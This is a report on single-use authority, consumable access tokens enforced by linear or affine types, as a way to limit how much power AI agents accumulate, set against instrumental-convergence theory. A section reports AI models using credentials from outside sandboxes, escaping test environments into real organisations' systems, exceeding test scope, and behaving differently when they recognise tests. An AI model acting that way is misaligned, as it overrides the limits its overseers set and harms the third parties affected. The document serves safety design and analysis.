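# Single-use authority as a limit on how much power AI agents can accumulate

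## Background: permissions that last and permissions that are used up

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as sending an email, editing a file or moving money. Suppose a company's agent must pay a supplier's $500 invoice. The company could store its bank login where the agent can read it, but the agent could then log in again the next day and pay somebody else. Alternatively, the company could give the agent a token that works only once, to pay this supplier $500 for this invoice. The agent could still pay the invoice, but the token would give it no further access to the account.

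"Single-use authority" means building an agent's access out of tokens that are used up when the agent uses them. It matters to AI safety because of instrumental convergence, the claim that capable agents with very different goals would all tend to gather access and resources, since these help with almost any goal. An agent whose permissions disappear as it uses them has trouble stockpiling them. Whether it also has trouble building up power is a harder question, in large part because the answer depends on a distinction between two words that ordinary English treats as near-synonyms.

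### Permission and authority

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the company. A permission is an act that the system will let the agent perform directly. The bank login gives the agent a standing permission, which it can use repeatedly. The invoice token is a single-use permission, which is used up once the agent exercises it. A trusted component, called the issuer, has to create such tokens and give them to agents. In the example, the issuer might be a small program in the finance department that turns an approved invoice into a token.

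Authority is wider than permission because it covers everything an agent can do with its permissions, including indirectly through other programs or people. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but if Alice's code sends Bob a copy of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file. Alan Karp, a researcher on access control, gave an everyday example in a mailing-list reply to Nicol's *Permity* (2026). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a website's home page, but anyone who requests the page can see its contents. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the contents were secret.

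In the invoice example, the agent with the $500 token has permission only to pay the invoice. But when the money arrives, the supplier ships the goods or switches on a software subscription. The agent has no permission to ship anything from the supplier's warehouse, but it has the authority to make the shipment happen, and using up the token doesn't bring the goods back. Karp adds in the same thread that authority changes whenever the service at the other end changes its behaviour, even if the permission stays the same. For example, a narrow token issued in March could give the agent more authority in June because the supplier has started to give every paying customer an administrator account.

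The proposal therefore depends on how much, if at all, limiting permissions also limits authority. Miller and Shapiro show that an analyst who knows only the arrangement of permissions can derive a loose bound on authority, which counts every effect that could travel along any permitted path. To tighten the bound, the analyst must know how the programs along those paths behave. Nobody fully knows this for a supplier outside the company's systems. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both notions for a small programming calculus.

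### Ambient authority and least privilege

Most software today runs on very broad standing permissions. Ambient authority is the access a program has because it runs under someone's account. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from a security company, credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble and retells the field's standard cautionary tale. At Tymshare, a firm that rented out computer time, the FORTRAN compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, alongside the billing records. The compiler also let users choose a file for debugging output. If a user chose the billing file, the compiler wrote to it, because the compiler had permission even though the user did not. Norm Hardy, who described the flaw, named it the confused deputy. The compiler's permissions depended on which program it was, not on whose request it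 was carrying out.

Miller and Shapiro make the same point with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's shell passes two names to the program `cp`, which must find and open the files itself. To do that for whatever names a user might type, `cp` needs access to every file the user can reach. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files first and passes them to `cat` already open, so `cat` needs no other access. (On ordinary systems `cat` still runs with all of the user's access, which is what Miller and Shapiro object to.) Giving an agent a bank login and the text of an invoice is like using `cp`. The invoice token is closer to `cat`, since the same token both specifies the payment and permits it.

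Like `cp`, most AI agents run with all of their user's permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that coding agents run with the developer's full privileges. Semgrep describes how access adds up when an agent program connects to several tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. If one server offers files, another a database, another email and another a command shell, the model can call all of them during any task. An agent that only needs to search email can therefore also run shell commands. The agent can accumulate this access without seeking power, because its users keep connecting more tools.

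The traditional remedy is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. The main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Miller and Shapiro point out that the principle could mean either least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. For the invoice, least permission is easy because it covers one payment of one amount to one payee. Least authority would also require some control over what the supplier does next.

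Designers usually apply least privilege to the breadth of access, which is separate from its duration. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents (Zhu and Cai, 2026), treats what an agent may change and whether its credentials survive from one step or session to the next as independent dimensions. An agent could have a very narrow permission that lasts for years, or a sweeping one that lasts a second. Read strictly, least privilege already points towards single use, because an agent assigned to pay one invoice needs no access after paying it.

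### Object capabilities

Single-use permissions build on an older alternative to ambient authority. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, as *Early Capability Architectures* recounts, in a design for a hypothetical operating system. Each computation in that design had a list of capabilities, and each entry located an object and indicated what the computation could do with it. A capability, then, is an unforgeable token that names a resource and the acts allowed on it, and holding the token is what permits the act. (AI researchers also use the word for a model's skills. Here it always means the token.)

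Miller and others developed this into the object-capability model, the subject of much of Miller's later work, including the dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006). A program in the model can affect the rest of the system only by sending messages along references that it holds. A reference both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. A program can start with a reference, get one by creating the thing it refers to, or receive one from another program that already has it. Miller and Shapiro summarize these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references connects two groups of programs, none can ever form, because no program can pass a reference from one group to the other.

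Miller and Shapiro treat plain data differently. In their account, any program that can work out a value has it, whether the value is the number 3 or somebody's private key. The company's bank login is just text, so deleting the file doesn't make it single-use. An agent that has read the login can enter it again for as long as the bank accepts it. Something outside the agent's control has to invalidate the login after one use.

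Object capabilities don't provide that by themselves. Miller and Shapiro state that their model assumes reusable references, and a program that passes a reference along also keeps it. In the Unix example, `cat` can read its one open file repeatedly. The model restricts where access can come from and what it reaches, but not how many times it can be used.

### The proposal

Single-use authority adds the missing limit through three rules: an agent cannot copy a permission, the permission vanishes when the agent uses it, and only a trusted issuer can make new ones. All three are necessary. If the agent could copy the invoice token, it could make twenty copies and pay $10,000. If the token survived use, it would work like the bank login but permit fewer kinds of action. If the agent could make its own tokens, it could replace each one as it spent it.

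*Single Use Object Capabilities*, a page of design patterns for the programming language Pony, gives a small working example of a service that returns a fresh number each time a program calls it with a token. With an ordinary token, a caller can make unlimited calls. Having the service remember its callers is little help, because a caller can invent a new identity for every request. The pattern therefore uses a kind of value to which the compiler allows only one usable reference, and requires the caller to give it up to make the call. The main program starts with root authority, from which all other tokens derive. It makes ten tokens, and the service returns ten numbers. The page notes that deciding which operations a token permits is separate from deciding how many times a program can perform them.

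The nearby designs are easy to mistake for this one. In the language Austral, Austral's *Capability-Based Security* explains, a program cannot duplicate a capability or conjure one up. But the functions that read and write the protected settings only borrow the capability, so the program can go on calling them until it gives the capability back. That is two parts out of three. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability for agent tools as a tuple

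$$c = (t, \mathit{params}, \mathit{scope}, \mathit{ttl}, \sigma_c)$$

in which *t* is the tool, *params* restricts the arguments, *scope* is read, write or execute, *ttl* is a time limit and σ is the issuer's cryptographic signature. Before each call the system checks that the agent holds a valid capability for the tool, that the arguments and the type of operation fall within it, and that it has not expired. None of those checks counts uses. An agent with a five-minute capability to pay $500 could pay as many times as it can manage in five minutes, unless the payment service itself refuses duplicates.

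A draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, describes a credential closer to the invoice token. It is short-lived and covers a single concrete transaction, with the exact tool, arguments and target fixed in advance. But a signed token is just a string of data, and copies of it look the same. Schrock (2026) observes in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token alone cannot enforce a shared budget when several copies of a service are running. Enforcing the budget also requires a lasting record of what the agent has already spent.

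The system still contains a standing permission. The issuer needs a permanent connection to the company's bank account to create each new token, just as Pony's main program keeps its root authority after making the ten tickets. The proposal moves lasting access out of the agent and into a component that is hopefully small, simple and easy to inspect. If the agent can alter the issuer, or can get it to approve any request, single use achieves very little.

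### Ancestry, and who has proposed it for agents

Capabilities date from 1966, and in 1987 Jean-Yves Girard formulated linear logic, in which a proof must use each assumption exactly once. Programming languages later took from this work the distinction between linear types, which require a program to use a value exactly once, and affine types, which allow it to be used at most once (*Hey Pentti, We Did It Again!*, 2025). In 2007 security researchers applied the same idea to access control with consumable credentials, which authorise a limited number of uses. By 2026 the idea had a new application in tool-using AI agents, where a single-use permission applies to an individual tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the individual tool call as the natural unit for analysing an agent's access, because plans, retrieved documents and other agents can all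 come between the principal's request and the act.

Few writers have proposed linear types for agents. The boldest proposal is Björn Roberg's *Linear Types for Agent Safety*, a blog post that lists the AI model Claude as co-author. Roberg would turn the key to an online service into a value that an agent's code can use only once, so a second call needs a second key. In the main example, an agent consumes read access to one directory of log files and 1,000 units of computation, and produces a report. If its code tries to write a file, it fails the type check and never runs. Roberg expects model-written code to be messy and proposes four levels of trust, from a small human-written core with strict linear types down to a fallback that tracks tokens while the program runs. One of the middle levels lets trusted agents duplicate resources as long as the system logs it, which gives up linear types'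 ban on copying.

Roberg reports no experiments, and the claim that a well-typed agent is "safe by construction" goes too far. The types limit which acts the agent performs, but its authority also includes what a misleading report leads its reader to do, which the types don't limit.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Linear Logic & Type Systems* models trust itself as something an agent spends. Its central formula is

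$$\text{TrustGrant}(\text{Principal}, \text{Agent}, \text{Budget}) \multimap \text{ExecutionPermission}(\text{Agent}, \text{Task})$$

where the arrow means that the system consumes what is on the left to produce what is on the right. The site allows for exceptions, such as roles that persist. It also includes a sketch in the language Rust, with a comment claiming that the compiler will reject any program that drops a budget without returning it. That is wrong, since Rust lets a program discard a value silently, as the same site's longer survey, *Linear Logic for Delegation Risk Budgets*, correctly explains. The slip is harmless for the purpose of limiting power (a permission that the agent throws away gives it nothing), but it is a fair indication of how far this work is from a tested system. The survey itself lists as an open question whether anyone can prove that agents never overrun such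 budgets.

Two other projects have more engineering behind them and narrower aims. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and offers a Rust library that represents a budget as an affine value. *Token Budgets* rejects strictly linear types because an agent that finishes under budget or stops on an error should be free to leave the rest unused. Likewise, an agent that discovers the invoice is fake should be able to let the token lapse. Alcides Fonseca describes Aeonbox, a program that runs an agent on GitHub tasks without giving it a terminal. Aeonbox creates a linear session object, and each step of the agent's code must consume the current session before it can go on. This is meant to stop the code from acting on an out-of-date session.

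The proposals target leaked keys, runaway bills and stale sessions, and the wider security literature mostly deals with an outsider who plants instructions in a document that the agent reads. None of this work is a study of power-seeking, so applying it to an agent that gathers power on its own account is an inference. The inference has some support, because a missing permission blocks an act whatever the reason behind the attempt. In Semgrep's example, an agent with read access to some quarterly reports finds a hidden instruction to delete all files, and the server refuses because the agent has no capability to delete. The server would also refuse if deleting the files had been the agent's own plan. But an outsider's planted instruction usually calls for something the agent was never supposed to do, whereas an agent with plans of its own could stay within its permissions and choose permitted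 acts whose effects last.

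## Why an agent might accumulate power, and what single use would change

An agent might plan to keep access for reasons specific to its training, and nobody can list all of those reasons in advance. Theorists of instrumental convergence try to avoid needing such a list by assuming almost nothing about an agent's final goals and asking what intermediate goals it would have.

### The argument for instrumental convergence

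Most of the discussion goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues its instrumental goals because they help with something else. Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would improve the agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. The usual candidates are staying in operation, acquiring resources, gathering information, reasoning better, and preventing changes to the agent's final goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an agent sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

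A reusable bank login fits the pattern. Suppose one version of the invoice agent aims to pay suppliers quickly, another to keep the company's costs down, and a third to enrich a stranger. The login would help all three, though none of them has it as a goal in itself. The first could pay the next invoice without waiting for the finance department, the second could check old payments for double charges, and the third could send money to the stranger.

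Omohundro and Bostrom rarely used the word "power" explicitly. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) writes that later writers grouped survival, resources and information under that term because each increases an agent's ability to affect what happens. Tarsney also lists three other premises the argument needs to predict catastrophe: intelligence does not bring good goals with it (Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis"), developers cannot ensure before release that training has removed the tendency to seek power, and a superhuman agent that wanted power would be catastrophically dangerous. The formal work addresses only whether agents tend to seek power.

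### Power as average achievable value

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the best-known proof in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad's critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), gives a somewhat simplified version. The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. The agent discounts rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy earns the largest total discounted reward.

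Someone who knew the rewards could measure how good a position is by what an optimal policy would earn from there. Turner and colleagues assume that nobody knows the rewards, so they average over the reward functions that the agent might have:

$$\mathrm{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the most that an agent with reward function R can earn starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in that state, since power concerns the future, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula maximizes for each reward function separately before averaging, so a state scores highly if agents with many different goals could each do well from it.

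Turner and colleagues compare two positions by where an agent could go from each. Every policy produces a record of how often, with discounting, the agent would visit each state. One position offers at least as many options as another if its set of possible records contains the other's, where the modeller may first swap the labels on some states. By their first theorem, a position with more options in this sense has at least as much power on "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that, for any beliefs about the rewards, if we shuffle which state gets which reward in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the position with more options as favour the other one. A second theorem extends this result to acts. Moving into the region with more options is optimal at least as often as moving into the smaller region, provided the agent can reach those regions only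 through those acts.

In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right where it can move slightly more freely, or shut down. Once shut down, it stays shut down, so this choice leaves it the fewest options, and under most reward functions shutdown ranks below either room. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

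In a model like this, once an agent has spent its single-use invoice token, it can't reach any payment from its current state. An unspent token keeps that option open, so an agent that prefers open options has a reason to hold on to its tokens. Single use prevents an agent from keeping a permission it has used, but not from accumulating unused ones, which is a good reason for tokens to expire.

### A more general version, and its limit

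Turner and colleagues assume that an agent's goals take the form of rewards that add up over time. Tarsney drops this assumption and uses decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. At any point in the tree, the agent's available lotteries are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about with some strategy. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is drawn at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, must not exclude any region of possible utility functions, and must have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

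On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. An agent whose favourite lottery is available in both positions is equally likely to choose either, but some agents prefer one of the extra lotteries, and they choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1. This is because the larger set always contains a lottery slightly better than the best one in the smaller set, which shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might work this way, though Tarsney grants that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

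The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that the results are elementary but still informative, partly because they imply that an agent may accept a loss or a risk to reach the more powerful position.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one option's outcomes rarely include all of another's. Tarsney therefore also compares sets by size, ignoring which particular outcomes they contain. This gives weaker results. If one set merely contains a relabelled copy of another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but sometimes only equally likely. If the copy lies inside the larger set, away from its edges, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger one.

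Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then faces equal chances of the other three. On the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the rest with a chance of one in six. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome takes the first branch, where it is certain to be satisfied, because the second leaves a one-in-six chance of the outcome it doesn't want. An agent that cares about only one outcome takes the second branch, where its chance is a half instead of a third. Which branch more agents choose depends on how many are easy to please and how many are hard to please, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals.

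This gap weakens the case for single use less than one might expect. An agent with the bank login can do anything that an otherwise identical agent with only the invoice token can do, since it can pay the one invoice and leave the login alone. The second agent's options are a subset of the first's, so Tarsney's simplest definition applies, as long as holding the login has no drawbacks of its own, such as closer supervision. The gap still matters when a designer has to compare different kinds of permission, such as a standing permission to read one folder and a single-use permission to send an email to anyone, because there is no general theory of power that establishes which is safer.

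Tarsney finds the theory most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly any agent of the kind Tarsney describes would find such power attractive. The theory is much less predictive in a world with many strong parties, where grabbing power is risky and means giving up other things the agent wants.

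### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that these theorems are too weak to support the argument built on them. On Thorstad's reading, Bostrom's claim conflates the idea that power would help with many goals with the idea that many agents will pursue it. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

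Turner and colleagues prove theorems that support the claim that an agent would avoid shutdown, but they only conjecture that it would go on to seize resources. An agent that keeps its options open might be doing so to save the whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each of them the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' second theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there over entering either room. If real agents would go, engineers have an easy fix for power-seeking. But real agents would surely notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, which means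 that counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, both here and in the shutdown case. The same objection applies to counting permissions. An agent that may read 10,000 nearly identical log files has more permissions than an agent that may sign one contract, but it probably does not have more power.

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though most reshuffled versions of its values would favour staying on. Drawing conclusions about real agents from the reshuffled versions requires showing that training could easily have produced them. Thorstad doubts this, and compares the case to a person who helps an old lady across the street. That person's values could in principle have been reversed, so that robbing her seemed better, but nobody assigned them at random. Thorstad adds that language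 models show a good deal of moral understanding, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. This is thin evidence, because it is one answer to one question from an old model and doesn't show what an agent with tools will do in the middle of a task.

Tarsney's paper, partly a reply to a 2024 version of Thorstad's, answers the objection that the theorems depend on the special assumptions of reinforcement learning. It does not answer the objection about random goals, and Tarsney concedes that real agents may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how strong an argument is needed to justify worry. Tarsney thinks a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to justify it. Thorstad thinks the current level of policy interest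 calls for a correspondingly strong argument.

The case for single-use authority needs a much weaker claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The company has a reason to take back the login if the agent might someday find a use for it that the company would dislike. If Thorstad is right, the company still has that reason, but it changes how much inconvenience the company should accept. A few seconds' delay per invoice needs little justification, but rebuilding every agent around single-use tokens needs more.

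### Three rooms and three keys

An example constructed for this report, not taken from any of these papers, shows how much single use removes. Three rooms each contain a prize. The value of each prize to the agent is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. As in Turner and colleagues' definition, the agent knows these values before it acts. It keeps the prize from any room it opens.

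| Key | Average value, 3 rooms | Average value, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Standing key to all rooms | 1.5 | 49.5 |
| Single-use key to any one room | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Single-use key to one named room | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the standing key the agent takes all three prizes, which are worth 0.5 each on average. With a single-use key to any room it takes the best one. The chance that all three prizes are worth less than x is x³, so the average value of the best prize is

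$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 3x^2\,dx=\tfrac{3}{4}$$

An agent with a key to a named room gets whatever is there. The issuer picked the room without regard to the agent's preferences, so its contents are worth 0.5 to the agent on average.

Limiting the number of uses and naming the act restrict an agent in different ways. A limit on uses alone still lets the agent choose what to do, and that choice is worth more when there are more options. With 99 rooms, a single-use key to any of them almost always gets the agent something close to the best prize in the building, while a key to one named room is still worth 0.5. A token for "one email, to anyone" is like a single-use key to any room in an enormous building, whereas the invoice token is like a key to a named room. The benefit of naming also depends on who chooses the room. If the issuer always grants the agent a key to whichever room it requests, the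 named key is worth 0.75 again. If the agent can make three such requests, the total is back to 1.5.

However the issuer limits the other keys, the agent would still prefer the standing key, because it is at least as good in every draw. Single use removes an option without removing the agent's motive for wanting it, and a tighter limit can strengthen that motive. Suppose the agent could try to steal the standing key before learning what the prizes are worth, but would end up with nothing if it failed. With the any-room key, it would gain on average from trying if the chance of failure were below one half. With only the named-room key, it has less to lose, so it would gain on average at any chance of failure below two thirds. Tarsney likewise argues that an agent may take large risks to gain absolute power if its alternative is very little influence. All of this assumes an agent that cares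 only about the prizes, and an aversion to stealing keys would change the thresholds. But a designer who can't verify that aversion should expect narrower permissions to require stronger security against theft.

### Permissions, assets and influence

An agent's power can build up in at least three forms. It holds permissions, such as logins and tokens. It may also acquire assets, such as money, computing time or a paid account with a supplier. And it may gain knowledge from what it reads, or influence as people come to trust its suggestions. Using up a token reduces only the agent's permissions, so it keeps any assets, knowledge or influence it gained by using the token.

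Single use directly limits only an agent's permissions, and how well it limits their total depends on what the issuer grants. It indirectly limits assets, influence and knowledge by reducing the number of actions an agent can take to gain them. But one action can be enough. Using a limited permission to get something that gives lasting power is called conversion. For example, an agent that uses a single-use permission to read a customer database still knows what it read after the permission is gone.

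Tarsney's results suggest that an agent that can't collect permissions still has strong reason to collect information and all-purpose resources. Free information can never shrink an agent's set of available lotteries, since the agent can always ignore what it has learned. All-purpose resources come closest to being something every agent wants more of.

An agent can also use one of these stocks to increase another. In a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish an AI system's permissions, the authorisations it has received, from its "affordances", the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its surroundings offer. They recommend restricting both, and warn that very advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of either. In the invoice example, an agent that had won the finance clerk's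 trust could use that influence to get a steady supply of new tokens, each issued and used up according to the rules.

### Do models use access that nobody gave them?

The theorems concern idealised agents, but a fair amount of evidence about real ones has emerged since the summer of 2026. Much of it comes from sandboxes, isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic ran its Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

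The figures appear to come from Siren, an evaluation that O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe for Anthropic in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren gives a model a routine task and places something that would help with it outside the sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that the newer Claude models still reached outside in somewhere between one case in five and one in three, but that misbehaviour followed much less often than it had with their predecessors. The 3.1% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of cases in which Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary at all. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%, which suggests that some of the behaviour comes from unclear boundaries more than from a determination to get past them.

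AI models have also broken into real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. A model that believes its target is imaginary isn't knowingly trespassing, so these cases are stronger evidence of careless testing than of a drive for power. Anthropic then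 searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to explain away because the institute deliberately connected the model, Mythos 5, to the internet. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

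Models sometimes use access that nobody gave them, but there is much less evidence that they gather it for later. In September 2026, Anthropic reported problem behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of monitored Mythos 5.1 completions, and judged that these served the user's task rather than an independent goal. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception or evasion of oversight. The models seem to reason instrumentally within a single job, taking whatever helps them finish it. This fits the modest claim that extra access is useful for many goals, but does not directly support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

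The low rates are also uncertain because models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's reviewers found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Those audits are separate from the sandbox test, but the same doubt applies to the 3.1%.

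Single-use permissions would have helped with only some of this behaviour. A credential left outside a sandbox is dangerous because it still works. If it had been a single-use token that its owner had already used, a model that found it would have gained nothing. But a model that gets in through a software flaw never presents a token, so limiting each token to one use can't stop it.

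## How a type system makes a permission usable only once

A programming language's type system can enforce two of the three rules behind single-use authority before a program runs, by ruling out the copying and reuse of tokens. Ensuring that only the issuer can create tokens takes some extra care.

### What a type checker does

A type describes a kind of value, such as a number, a piece of text or a payment token. A function's type specifies what the function takes in and returns. A type checker reads a program without running it and works out the type of each expression from the types of its parts. If a program divides a supplier's name by 500, no rule gives a type to the result, so the checker rejects the program. In languages such as Rust and Haskell, a program that fails the check never runs. Standard Python doesn't do this check, so the error appears only when the program reaches the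 faulty line, possibly months later.

Checking a program in advance covers every path through it, including paths that nobody thought to test. However, because the checker has to account for all possible runs, it also rejects some programs that would have run correctly.

An ordinary type checker doesn't count how many times a program uses a value. If `token` is a payment token and `pay` is a function that accepts payment tokens, the checker accepts `pay(token)` however many times the program repeats it. To make the checker count, language designers dropped the rule that an assumption can be used more than once, which most logicians had taken for granted.

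### Copying and discarding assumptions

The Curry–Howard correspondence matches each type to a logical formula and each program to a proof (Bagrel, 2026, *Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional Programming Settings*). The program's inputs correspond to the proof's assumptions, so a program that uses an input twice matches a proof that uses an assumption twice.

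Ordinary reasoning allows this without comment. Someone who has assumed that a number is even can appeal to that fact five times, or never. Logicians who write these habits down as explicit rules call them contraction and weakening:

$$\frac{A, A \vdash B}{A \vdash B}\ \text{(contraction)}\qquad\qquad \frac{\vdash B}{A \vdash B}\ \text{(weakening)}$$

The symbol ⊢ means that the assumptions on its left are enough to derive the conclusion on its right, and the horizontal line means that what is below it follows from what is above it. By contraction, if two copies of A are enough to derive B, then one copy is enough. By weakening, a conclusion still follows if we add an assumption it doesn't need. Both rules make sense for facts, but contraction makes no sense for money, since $500 doesn't pay two $500 invoices.

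Girard's linear logic drops both rules by default. Bagrel shows the effect by trying to prove T ⊸ (T ⊗ T), which would turn one T into two. (A ⊸ B means consuming A to produce B, and A ⊗ B means having both A and B at once.) The proof fails because each half of the pair needs its own T and the assumption supplies only one. Ordinary logic would use contraction to copy the assumption. Girard also added a marker, written "!", for formulas that a proof may copy and discard freely, so T ⊗ T can be proved from !T.

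Type systems inherit these choices:

| Type system | Copying (contraction) | Discarding (weakening) | Uses of each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | allowed | allowed | any number |
| Affine | forbidden | allowed | at most one |
| Linear | forbidden | forbidden | exactly one |

Only the ban on copying limits an agent's power. The ban on discarding forces the agent to use every permission it receives. That can help when the program must close a file or hand back a key, but it is an odd requirement for a permission to make a payment.

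### Reusable things and single-use things

A language in which every value was single-use would be miserable to program in. The invoice agent needs its token to work once, but it should be able to call the function `pay` and read the supplier's name as often as it likes. Garg, Bauer and colleagues, in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, faced the same problem in access control. Their example of a single-use permission is a $10 cheque, which the payee can cash once, while other certificates stay valid however often their holder shows them. They keep the two kinds of assumption in separate zones. Programming languages can do the same, with judgements of the form

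$$\Gamma;\Delta \vdash t : A$$

This means that the program *t* has type *A*, provided it uses each thing in Δ only once. It can use the things in Γ without limit. For the invoice agent, Γ contains `pay`, of type Token ⊸ Receipt, and Δ contains `token`, of type Token.

The zones matter most when a program has two parts. The rule for building a pair is

$$\frac{\Gamma;\Delta_1\vdash t:A\qquad \Gamma;\Delta_2\vdash u:B}{\Gamma;\,\Delta_1,\Delta_2\vdash (t,u):A\otimes B}$$

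Both parts get all of Γ, but the checker must split Δ into two non-overlapping pieces, and each part may use only its own piece. The rule for calling a function splits Δ the same way between the function and its argument. The splitting ends at individual names, and a name passes if it appears in Γ or in the piece of Δ that has reached it. A linear checker also requires that this piece contain nothing else, while an affine checker allows leftovers.

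### Paying the same invoice twice

Suppose the agent writes a program that pays the supplier twice and returns both receipts:

```
(pay(token), pay(token))
```

The checker begins with the whole expression, which is a pair, so it must divide Δ. There is only one thing in Δ to divide. Say it gives `token` to the left half. That half is a function call, where `pay` comes from Γ and `token` is available as the argument, so it passes with type Receipt. The right half now has an empty Δ, shown here by a dot:

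$$\frac{\Gamma;\ \mathit{token}\vdash \mathit{pay}(\mathit{token}):\mathrm{Receipt}\qquad \Gamma;\ \cdot\ \vdash \mathit{pay}(\mathit{token}):\ ?}{\Gamma;\ \mathit{token}\vdash(\mathit{pay}(\mathit{token}),\,\mathit{pay}(\mathit{token})):\ ?}$$

The right half still has `pay`, but the check fails at the argument because `token` is in neither zone and no rule applies. If the right half gets `token` instead, the left half fails. A single token can't be divided any other way, so the checker rejects the program and the agent makes no payment.

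A practical checker doesn't have to guess how to divide Δ. It can check the left half with everything, note what that half used, and pass on the remainder. Programmers also tend to write the two payments one after the other:

```
let first = pay(token);
let second = pay(token);
```

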